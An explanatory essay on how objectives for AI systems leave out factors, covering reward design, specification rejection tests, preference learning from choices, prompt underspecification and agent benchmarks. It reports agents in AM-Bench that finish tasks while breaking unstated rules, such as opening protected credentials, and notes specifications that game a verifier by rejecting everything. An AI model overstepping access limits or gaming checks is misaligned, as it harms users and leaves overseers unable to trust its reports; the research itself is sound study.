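The car's reward function includes collisions but gives them too little weight. The same check would catch the dinner assistant's fault, where the score ranks the canteen above the noodle bar, though the user prefers the noodle bar, because it leaves out a factor. The check therefore detects more kinds of fault than the equal-scores test, but it does not show which kind is present.

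A designer who mistakes a missing factor for a wrong weight may hide the problem instead of fixing it. If he doubles the deduction for waiting, the noodle bar scores 5 points to the canteen's 4, and the objective no longer conflicts with the user's preference. Later the canteen buys insulated boxes, and its $7 meals arrive hot. They are now worth 8.5 to the user, more than any other meal, but the patched objective still ranks them last. Before changing a weight, the designer should ask whether the user would still object if the two meals were equally hot.

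Checking for *reward shaping* reveals a common way that designers leave out the real goal. Many of the published functions rewarded driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues repeat the field's standard advice to measure the outcomes one wants and let the system work out how to achieve them.

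Tuning a reward function by trial and error makes such faults harder to find. A designer who keeps adjusting it until the car drives well removes the faults that show up in the test conditions. If the reward function omits a factor that never varied in those conditions, the omission remains, and the good test results make the function look complete.

### Counting the wrong outputs that get through

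Programmers who need certainty write a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program's output must satisfy, and use a verifier to prove that the program meets it. The proof doesn't show that the specification includes every requirement that matters, since any program meets a specification that requires nothing.

A *rejection test* measures how complete a specification is. The tester produces outputs known to be wrong and counts how many the specification rejects. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated this for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A language model generates inputs, the program runs on them to produce the right outputs, and the model then generates plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. The score is the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

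The main example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

| Input | Right output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
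| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4. The stronger one still accepts a wrong output, and the programmer can see from that output that the specification needs a rule for empty lists.

In another example, a program searches for a named item and reports whether it found one. The reference specification in the researchers' dataset required that a match exist whenever the program reports one. It set no requirement for when the program reports no match, and it rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. An earlier training method rewards a model only for writing a specification logically stronger than the reference. It gave the full reward to a specification that added a rule for items in the first position, although this rejected only 5 of the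 8. A model trained on rejection scores wrote the full rule, which rejected all 8. A designer who checks an objective against someone else's list of factors similarly risks stopping once the objective improves on an incomplete list.

High scores are still rare. Huang and colleagues trained a small model this way, and on the main benchmark its first-attempt specifications rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs on average. The figure was 18.2% before the training and 19.6% for GPT-5.1, a much larger OpenAI model.

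A bad specification can also get a high rejection score, since one that forbids every output rejects all the wrong ones. When the researchers removed the reward for passing the verifier from a smaller model's training, the rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications were provably true of their programs than before training. The tester therefore needs to check that the specification accepts right outputs as well as count the wrong ones it rejects.

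The same procedure works for the dinner assistant. The designer starts with a good dinner, the hot noodles at $11 in 20 minutes, and spoils it in one way at a time. Suppose he tries seven versions: the noodles cost $30, take 90 minutes, arrive cold, leak, contain something the user is allergic to, come from the wrong order, or repeat last night's dish. The objective gives the first two lower scores but gives the other five the same 7 points as the good dinner, so it scores 2/7 on the rejection test. Each of those five forms a tied pair with the original, so the rejection test also produces pairs for the equal-scores test. A designer could test a grading rubric for a language model's answers in the same way.

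Software differs from dinner in how we can tell that a result is wrong. Huang and colleagues study programs that always give the same output for the same input, and they treat any other output as wrong. They call a specification complete if it describes the program tightly, so a specification can score 8/8 and still leave out something users need if the program leaves it out too. No program defines the right dinner, so the designer has to think of possible versions and a person has to judge which are worse.

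Even for software, a specification that rejects every wrong output in a test may still accept wrong outputs that nobody tried. Huang and colleagues treat a perfect score as ambiguous and ask a language model to look for weaknesses that the tests missed. Nobody has a list of all the ways a dinner can go wrong from which to draw a random sample. With such a sample, rejecting all 300 of 300 wrong outputs would justify 95% confidence that the specification accepts no more than about 1% of the wrong outputs on the list.

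### From stated aims to reward terms

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a step-by-step method for deriving an objective from a description of the task. The method is meant to prevent some of the faults that testing would otherwise find after the objective is written.

Designers first list every aim they can think of, then keep asking why each one matters until they reach aims that people want for their own sake. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimise time". Designers then find one or more measurable quantities for each of these fundamental aims, such as the duration of the trip in seconds.

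This usually produces more quantities than the designer wants to measure, so the second step uses causal links to reduce them. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and scores each quantity by how much effort it takes to measure. A quantity is *covered* if the designer selects it for the reward function, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total score that covers every quantity the designer has marked as mattering. To do this, the selection must block every causal path to the marked quantities from those with no causes in the graph. Finding such a selection is a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

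In a simple graph, time in transit and packaging both affect the temperature of a delivered dinner. If a thermometer in every box costs 10 units, logging the transit time costs 1 and recording the packaging costs 2, the algorithm selects time and packaging, for a total of 3, and counts temperature as covered. Selecting time alone would not be enough.

That guarantee applies only to what is in the graph. If the designer forgot that some kitchens hand over food already cold, the algorithm will still mark temperature as covered. If he never thought of variety, variety won't be in the graph. These omissions happen in the first step, which ends when the designer judges that the fundamental aims "satisfactorily cover" the original ones.

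Replacing an outcome with its causes is also in tension with the advice Knox and colleagues had stressed, to reward outcomes. An assistant rewarded for good packaging may buy an expensive box for a salad. Measurable stand-ins carry a similar risk. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions through peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but an emergency stop that prevents a collision would also produce high values.

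In the third step, a person sets the weights by choosing between pairs of imaginary outcomes, such as a $7 meal in 45 minutes and an $11 meal in 20 minutes. Because the reward is a weighted sum, each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The algorithm then picks the next pair to divide the remaining range roughly in half. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of factors times the logarithm of the required precision.

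The algorithm never asks a question that earlier answers have already settled, so a user's answers can never conflict with one another. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it makes missing factors harder to find, because contradictory answers may show that something outside the list is influencing the user. The imaginary meals are also described only by the listed factors, so a user who assumes that dinner is hot will answer every question without mentioning temperature.

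The framework makes the designer ask why each aim matters, which should make omissions less likely, and it gives a reviewer a graph to criticise. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether designers who follow it leave out fewer factors than those who simply write a list.

### Working backwards from losses

People who list what they want from a dinner delivery tend to name the good things about a meal and rarely mention that the courier should get home uninjured. Safety engineers start instead with the losses that must not happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turns those losses into constraints on what a system may do.

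The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then the conditions that could lead to them, which engineers call *hazards*. She draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every command in the diagram, she asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong moment, or to continue it for the wrong length of time. She writes a constraint to rule out each dangerous case, then looks for ways the system could violate it.

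Suppose the loss is an injured courier and the hazard is a courier riding too fast. One of the assistant's commands sets a delivery deadline, and this command is dangerous when the courier could meet the deadline only by speeding. The constraint is that the assistant must never set a deadline shorter than the safe riding time. An objective that rewards fast delivery does not include this constraint, and asking the diner about pairs of meals would probably not have revealed it.

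The diagram can also reveal missing information. If the loss is an allergic reaction, placing an order is dangerous whenever the assistant doesn't know the ingredients. The analyst may then find that no arrow carries ingredient lists from the restaurant to the assistant. Adding a penalty for allergens to the objective would help little until the assistant gets that data.

The analyst asks the same questions about every command, so she can cover the whole diagram, which a designer can't do with an open-ended list of wishes. But the analysis is only as complete as the losses and commands it starts from. Nobody is likely to list a week of identical dinners as a loss, so variety would still be missing from the objective. The method also produces limits on behaviour but no weights, so it can't determine how much extra a diner should pay for a hotter meal. If the assistant later learns to negotiate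 with restaurants, the analyst has to add that command to the diagram and ask her questions again.

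## Finding missing factors in people's choices

People's choices can carry information about factors that nobody wrote down. A diner who keeps passing over the cheapest, fastest meal has some reason for it, even if she never thinks to mention it when a designer asks what she wants. Systems that learn an objective from behaviour usually fit weights to a fixed list of *features*, the measurable quantities they use to represent factors. If the list leaves out a factor that matters, the fit may be poor, and a designer can check for a poor fit.

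### The choice model

The standard model of choice assumes that people pick better options more often, but not always. The probability that someone picks an option rises in proportion to exp(β*R*), where *R* is the reward the model assigns to the option and β is a number that is never negative. For two meals *A* and *B*, this gives

P(*A*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*)])).

The person is equally likely to pick either meal if β is 0, and almost always picks the one with the higher reward if β is very large. Researchers usually fix β in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates β from the person's behaviour and treats it as a measure of how well the listed features account for that behaviour.

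Suppose a user of the dinner assistant makes ten choices between two meals, and the assistant scores one meal exactly one point higher in each pair. When the score includes only price and speed, she picks the higher-scoring meal six times. The best-fitting β gives that meal a 0.6 probability of being chosen, so β = ln(6/4), about 0.41. The designer then adds temperature. If the gap in each pair is still one point and she picks the meal with the higher new score nine times, β rises to ln(9/1), about 2.2.

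| Features in the score | Choices predicted | Best-fitting β | Probability of her ten actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | – | 0 | 0.10% |
| Price and speed | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.12% |
| Price, speed and temperature | 9 of 10 | 2.2 | 3.9% |

Price and speed barely improve on a coin toss, while adding temperature makes her actual choices about 32 times as probable.

The two values of β are comparable only because the gap stayed at one point. If the designer multiplied every score by ten, β would fall to a tenth of its value and the predictions would stay the same. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by considering only sets of weights with the same overall size.

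A low β can also mean that the weights are wrong. The user may care far more about speed than the designer assumed, and a different balance of price and speed would predict nine choices without temperature. A low β suggests that something is missing from the list only if it stays low for all weightings, so the designer has to try the others first.

Ten choices are also very few. A factor with no connection to the user's choices would agree with at least nine of them about 1.1% of the time. If the designer tries 20 such factors, the chance that at least one agrees that often is about 19%. The designer therefore needs to test any factor that fits these choices on new ones.

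### A missing factor or an inconsistent person

A β of 0.41 also fits a user who wants only cheap, fast food but often taps the wrong meal. Adding features to the list would then only fit the noise from her mistakes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how the person chooses.

Designers can look for a missing factor by checking where the wrong predictions occur. Suppose both meals were hot in five of the ten pairs, and in the other five the meal that scored higher on price and speed was cold. The user chose the higher-scoring meal in all five hot pairs but in only one of the cold ones, which accounts for the six correct predictions. Adding temperature to the score corrects the four wrong predictions but makes one correct prediction wrong. If the four errors were random, the chance that all four would fall among the five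 cold pairs would be 5 in 210, or 2.4%. But a designer who divides the pairs in many different ways will eventually find a pattern by luck, so this one also needs to be tested on new choices.

Designers can also test for a missing factor by offering the same pair again. A user who picks the higher-scoring meal with a probability of 0.6 for every pair will make the same choice twice 52% of the time. If temperature instead explains nine choices in ten, she will repeat her choice 82% of the time. But the first choice may affect the second. For example, someone who values variety may switch to curry because she had noodles the day before.

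The designer can also widen the gap between the two meals' scores. In the choice model, a user with a β of 0.41 picks the better meal 60% of the time when it is one point ahead and 77% of the time when it is three points ahead. But if the higher-scoring meal is cold, a user who would take five points off for cold food will usually refuse it at both gaps.

These tests separate random slips from causes that repeat, but a repeated cause may still be something the user doesn't care about. If she tends to tap whichever meal is at the top of the screen, her disagreements with the score will also form a pattern, and a meal's position will predict her choices well. The designer can remove that influence by shuffling the order of the meals. In general, though, someone has to decide whether a feature that predicts choices reflects what the user wants or a bad habit.

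### When a model seems to choose better than people

In four of the ten choices above, the user took the hot meal even though it scored one point lower on price and speed. A designer who never doubts the list of factors will treat every such disagreement as the user's mistake. Because the assistant's choices would have scored an average of 0.4 points higher per meal, the designer might conclude that the assistant should choose for her.

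Economists call this error *omitted payoff bias*. A model seems to beat human decision-makers because the comparison counts only one of their aims. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date if released. In their simulation, following its predictions could have cut missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people.

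A judge may also care about violent crime, racial fairness or whether a defendant will lose a job. If she releases a riskier defendant for one of these reasons, a model that counts only missed court dates will classify her decision as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes, and found that an algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. This addresses the problem well for the aims they could measure, but it cannot rule out aims that the court records don't reflect, such as keeping a parent with a young child.

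### A robot that detects an inadequate list

Bobu and colleagues wanted a robot to detect that its list of factors was incomplete before it learned the wrong objective from someone's behaviour. Even methods that consider many possible objectives, such as inverse reward design, assume that one of them is right. Their robot instead updates its estimates of the weights together with β, which measures how well the person's behaviour fits a given weighting. If the most likely β is below a set threshold for every possible weighting, the robot can report that a factor may be missing.

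In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. For each demonstration, the researchers compared 19 ways of weighting these features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
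| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β and the right weights in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every weighting |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

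The first two results are what the method should produce. In the third case, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot found an explanation that fit them well but was false. The dinner assistant would make the same mistake if hot meals were also the fastest. Demonstrations that avoided the body but passed close to the laptop showed that a factor was missing.

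The last result is closer to a false alarm, because the robot had the right feature. Its formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path went straight down and then across. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like poor performance.

A second group of 12 people each corrected the arm once by pushing it while it moved. For corrections, the method estimates β by comparing a person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

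β = *k* / (2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)).

Here *u* is the actual push, *u*\* is the smallest equivalent push, *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the model's weight on effort. Suppose someone turning the cup upright also lowers the arm slightly. A much gentler push could have lowered it just as far, so β is small, which suggests that the person wasn't trying to lower it. In the experiment, β was significantly higher when people corrected a listed feature than when they corrected an unlisted one.

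The researchers then had 12 participants correct the robot as it worked, and the robot learned from their corrections. When people corrected for a feature missing from the robot's list, the robot that estimated β came closer to the intended behaviour than one that assumed a fixed β. When the feature was on the list, the two did not differ significantly. The robot that estimated β did better because it changed its weights less in response to corrections it could not explain. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle avoided learning something false about the table, but it still did not learn to hold the cup upright.

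Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their work is that a robot can explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong features. The problem gets worse as the number of features grows, because some combination of them will fit almost any single choice. A dinner assistant with 500 features might predict the user's ten choices perfectly even if temperature isn't one of them. The remedy is to collect more data from more varied situations, because a wrong explanation is less likely to fit all of it.

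### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects that its objective is missing a factor still needs a feature to represent that factor. It could ask for complete demonstrations and learn a reward from its raw measurements, but each demonstration would then have to teach both what matters and how to weigh it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) instead ask the person to teach only the missing feature.

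The person provides *feature traces*, movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, she starts with the robot arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. To teach temperature, a diner might arrange meals from hottest to coldest.

1. The robot detects a correction that gives a low β and asks for several traces.
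2. It trains a small neural network to give each state a value between 0 and 1. The value should fall along every trace, starting near 1 and ending near 0.
3. It adds the network to its list as a new feature with a weight of zero.
4. It returns to the correction it could not explain and uses it to update the new feature's weight.

Traces provide a lot of data for little effort because every pair of states along a trace is a comparison. A trace with 39 states, the average in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons.

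Bobu and colleagues first tested this with traces from an expert on a real robot arm. In three tasks, the robot already had two features and had to learn a third. They compared the method with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from complete demonstrations. Feature traces produced a learned reward closer to the true one, regardless of the amount of data.

They then asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features in a simulator using ten traces each. These features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to untrained ones. The researchers combined them into rewards, using an expert's corrections to set the weights. These rewards were more accurate than those that inverse reinforcement learning produced from expert demonstrations on the real robot.

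The researchers told the 12 participants which features to teach, so the study shows that people can convey a factor they already have in mind, but not that someone who pushes a robot away because something feels wrong can work out what to teach it. Bobu and colleagues also expect abstract features such as comfort to be harder to teach, because people may not know how to demonstrate them.

A system also can't learn a factor that its raw measurements don't capture. The robot could learn distance from a laptop because its 27 position measurements included the laptop's location. An assistant that receives only prices and delivery times could not learn about temperature from any number of traces. But more measurements do not always help. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because of accidental correlations between them, so the researchers reported results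 for one or the other.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a later version of the method, in which a person can teach each feature separately, without waiting for a correction to reveal that it is missing, and then give demonstrations that combine the features. The person has to decide which features to teach, so forgotten factors become a problem again.

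### Asking about neglected features

A system can fail to learn a feature on its list because the people who demonstrated the task paid no attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such features in the variation between demonstrations. People handle an aspect of a task more consistently when they are careful about it than when they neglect it.

Suppose a user's last ten dinners all cost between $11 and $13 and arrived within 20 to 25 minutes, but some were hot and some were cold. She may not care about temperature, or she may care and have had no way to control it because the menu didn't show it. Merker and colleagues represent this ambiguity by giving each feature its own β:

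P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ*(τ)),

where τ is a demonstration, φ*ᵢ* is its value on feature *i*, and θ*ᵢ* is how much the person cares about that feature. If she pays no attention to a feature, its β is close to 0, and the demonstrations are equally likely whatever the value of θ*ᵢ*. No analysis of the same demonstrations can then recover how much she cares. The robot has to ask.

To judge how much variation is unusual, the method simulates demonstrators who attend to different subsets of features and records how much each feature varies when attended to and when ignored. It then finds the set of neglected features that best fits the real demonstrations. The robot names these features using a sentence template, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives a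 high β to the features it asked about and a low β to the others.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. It received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more on the features it asked about. This method generally recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random. In tests with four added irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple, the language model GPT-5.2 removed irrelevant features before the analysis.

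The researchers then tested three versions of the request for help with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, asked after showing what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned.

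Much of that difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all features equally, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming a feature did change what people did, as they usually reported emphasising it, whereas people who had only watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn. But the main benefit was that the robot could reasonably assume which feature people were attending to.

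The experiment also did not test whether the method can detect a neglected feature. The robot's explanation always named the right feature, and the researchers told participants all four aims in advance. The evidence for detection therefore comes from simulated people, who either followed a feature or ignored it completely.

Asking for more demonstrations also makes people repeat a task they already found hard. In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers have the robot show a person two movements and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it has inferred about neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the two movements tend to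 differ in those features.

Across 20 simulated combinations of scene and neglected features, this method recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with a stove. In a separate study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Resetting the robot's beliefs and naming the neglected feature each significantly improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it more than expected from their separate effects.

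Here too, the study gave the robot the correct division into well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant features. In simulation, misclassifying a well-demonstrated feature as neglected made the robot discard what it had already learned correctly, so it started with more to learn.

Focusing on one feature also made trade-offs harder to learn. When one feature was neglected and simulated people considered only that feature, performance improved at first and then declined as the questions continued. Their answers provided a lot of information about the neglected feature but none about how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study with real people was unsure how much priority the named feature should have. A dinner assistant that asks only about temperature might learn that hot food is better but not whether it is worth another $3. Chat assistants that ask clarifying questions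 before starting a task can have the same problem.

Both papers assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. The robot can measure how distance from the laptop varies only because that distance is on the list. The methods can therefore find features that people neglected, but not features that nobody imagined. In the 2020 test, a low β can indicate that something is missing even if nobody has thought of it, but it doesn't show what is missing.

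### Letting data propose the features

Researchers can use language models to find candidate features instead of listing them by hand. A model represents text as thousands of numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-expresses those numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Researchers can look at the texts that activate a feature, describe the feature in words, and check whether it predicts which of two answers people prefer.

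*SparseRM* (2025) applies this to Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. The method selects the internal features that best separate preferred answers from rejected ones and builds a reward model from them. For a set of questions about truthfulness, the paper reports that four of the top ten features, based on their descriptions in a public database, relate directly to judging whether a statement is correct. The descriptions it gives include "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". A designer reading such a list could find a factor she had not thought of, or discover that the reward model relies on jokes as a sign of falsehood.

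In 2025, Movva and colleagues used a similar approach to explain the preference data itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers, described the resulting features in words, and estimated how each affected people's choices. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what an uninterpretable model could predict. Some preferences also reversed between settings. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while raters for two other datasets disliked them.

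This goes further than the robot methods because it can find features that nobody named in advance. However, it can find only features that vary between the answers people compared. If every dinner in the data arrived hot, temperature would not appear among the features, however much people cared about it. The model also has to represent the factor in some form. The features found this way predict people's choices, which may differ from what people want on reflection. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A designer could add "refuses less" to the objective or treat those votes as a fault to correct, but cannot tell from the votes alone which is right.

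### People have to recognise a factor first

Choosing between those two responses requires an assumption about how well people's behaviour reflects their wants, which researchers cannot infer from behaviour alone. In the choice model, a diner who picks hot food nine times in ten may like it hot and usually choose well, or like it cold and usually choose badly. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices, because exp(β*R*) equals exp((−β)(−*R*)). The model rules out the second only by requiring that β is never negative, which is an assumption about people that researchers make before they see any data.

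Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't help determine what she wants. "She always chooses what is best for her", "she always chooses what is worst for her" and "she has no preferences" are about equally simple. Each can explain any behaviour if there are no limits on what she might want or how she might err.

One objection to every method in this section is that somebody has to be able to recognise a factor before a system can learn it from data. For example, engineers who want to remove clickbait from a platform collect examples, train a classifier, correct its mistakes and repeat. Clickbait is roughly what people are likely to click on but would not really want to see, so the engineers cannot identify it from clicks. They use their own judgement of what readers want at every step. If they could not recognise clickbait, more data would only make the classifier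 better at predicting clicks.

The objection matters little in everyday cases, because people make similar assumptions about one another. Nearly any designer who sees someone reject cold noodles will guess that she wanted them hot, and will usually be right. These assumptions are less reliable when designers and users differ, or when a system puts people in situations that neither group has experienced.

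Recognizing a factor is also easier than naming it or writing it into a list. A person who can't say what bothers her about a robot's path can still provide a feature trace by moving the arm to where it stops bothering her. But she has to react to the factor in some way. If the dinners contain enough salt to damage her health over ten years and she can't taste the difference, her choices won't depend on salt. The assistant could then predict every choice with a high β and still omit salt.

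## Instructions, rubrics and specifications for language models

The robots in those experiments had no information about what people like beyond a short list of features. A dinner assistant built on a large language model starts with patterns learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If its designer writes only "order cheap food that arrives quickly", the assistant will probably still avoid cold noodles, because people who write about dinner nearly always want it hot. The written objective is still incomplete, but the model fills some of the gaps with predictions of what people usually want.

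Users and designers seldom see these guesses. An assistant that orders hot food doesn't usually mention that nobody asked for the food to be hot. A guess may also be wrong for a particular user, or change when the developer releases a new version of the model.

### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

A *prompt* is the text that tells a language model what to do. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Its example is a travel adviser whose prompt covers its tone and forbids it to make bookings, but does not specify whether it should remind people about visas.

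The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising on trips and describing products. Some came from existing prompts, and GPT-4o generated others from possible failures or models' actual mistakes. Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20, and automated checks measured how often the output met all of them.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning about the weather. A model is therefore least likely to meet the unstated requirements that a designer is also likely to forget, because they matter only when those circumstances arise.

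Defaults were also unstable. When an updated model replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim if the prompt didn't ask for that. A developer who had tested the old version could have lost this quality without changing the prompt.

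Models can miss requirements even when the prompt states them. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one, but when a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore tried an algorithm that searches for the best subset of requirements to state. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, it raised Llama's average accuracy across the three main tasks by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

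The best subset of requirements to include in a prompt depends on the model, so a designer needs to keep a full list of known requirements for testing each new version and put in the prompt only those the current model would otherwise miss. Newer models can probably follow longer prompts than the models in the study could, but testing a model against known requirements doesn't reveal any that are missing from the full list.

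### Agents that act on incomplete instructions

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a file system, so a wrong guess can do damage before anyone reads its answer. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred one kind of information at a time in 48 computer tasks. They tested five models with four *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, in 20,160 runs.

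| Information in the task | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. Agents without the constraints finished as often as fully informed ones, but every run they finished broke a rule from the full instructions. In one task, an agent sets permissions on a directory and must not open protected profiles or credentials. An agent that opens them can still set the permissions correctly, so someone who checked only the finished work would find nothing wrong.

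The 4.7% figure comes from tests in which the researchers gave agents tools that broke the constraints, and an agent that nobody has told about a restriction may have no way to infer it. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The result still limits how much designers can expect from a model's general knowledge. Models are trained on text about many of the customs that fill the gaps in human contracts, but they did not supply the restrictions these tasks needed.

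### Asking and its costs

An agent could ask about missing information before it acts. In the *AM-Bench* experiments, agents asked a question in 26.6% of underspecified runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. To estimate how much the answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. The estimated success rate rose by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. These estimates are on the high side because they assume one question recovers all the missing information.

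An agent can keep working when a constraint is missing, so it may have less reason to stop and ask than when it lacks a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in simulated science tasks. When the rule for deciding which box matches a result was removed, some agents chose a box without asking for the rule.

Models differ greatly in how readily they ask users to clarify a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models, each on 100 underspecified office tasks, with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of the way through Claude's. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

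Asking more questions does not always produce better results. In *LHAW* (2026), the benchmark that supplied those tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the most. On code repair, answers raised its success rate by 22 points to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 79% without answers and gained nothing from them. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of trials but gained the most per question. The benchmark sorts gaps in instructions by whether they cause failure, lead to a valid but unintended result, or make no difference, and asking about the last kind wastes the user's time.

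Suppose the dinner assistant guesses a factor correctly with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs the user *L* points, and answering a question costs her *q* points. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*L* > *q*.

Suppose each question loses the user half a point, so *q* is 0.5. If the assistant is 99% sure that she wants hot food and a cold meal would lose her five points, the expected loss from guessing is 0.05 points, so it should not ask. If it is 95% sure that she has no allergies and a mistake would lose her 1,000 points, the expected loss is 50 points, so it should ask. Asking about 20 factors to be safe would lose her 10 points, more than the noodles are worth to her. But the assistant can make this comparison only for a factor it has identified as missing, and *p* is its own estimate of the probability that its guess is right.

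### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers also use text as an objective in training. Mathematical answers are often easy to mark automatically, but a good medical explanation has many qualities, so developers increasingly grade such answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way:

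1. A stronger language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7–20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. Another model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A formula turns those decisions into a reward for each answer.
5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

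If *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. Here is an invented rubric for a question about reheating leftover rice safely.

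| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
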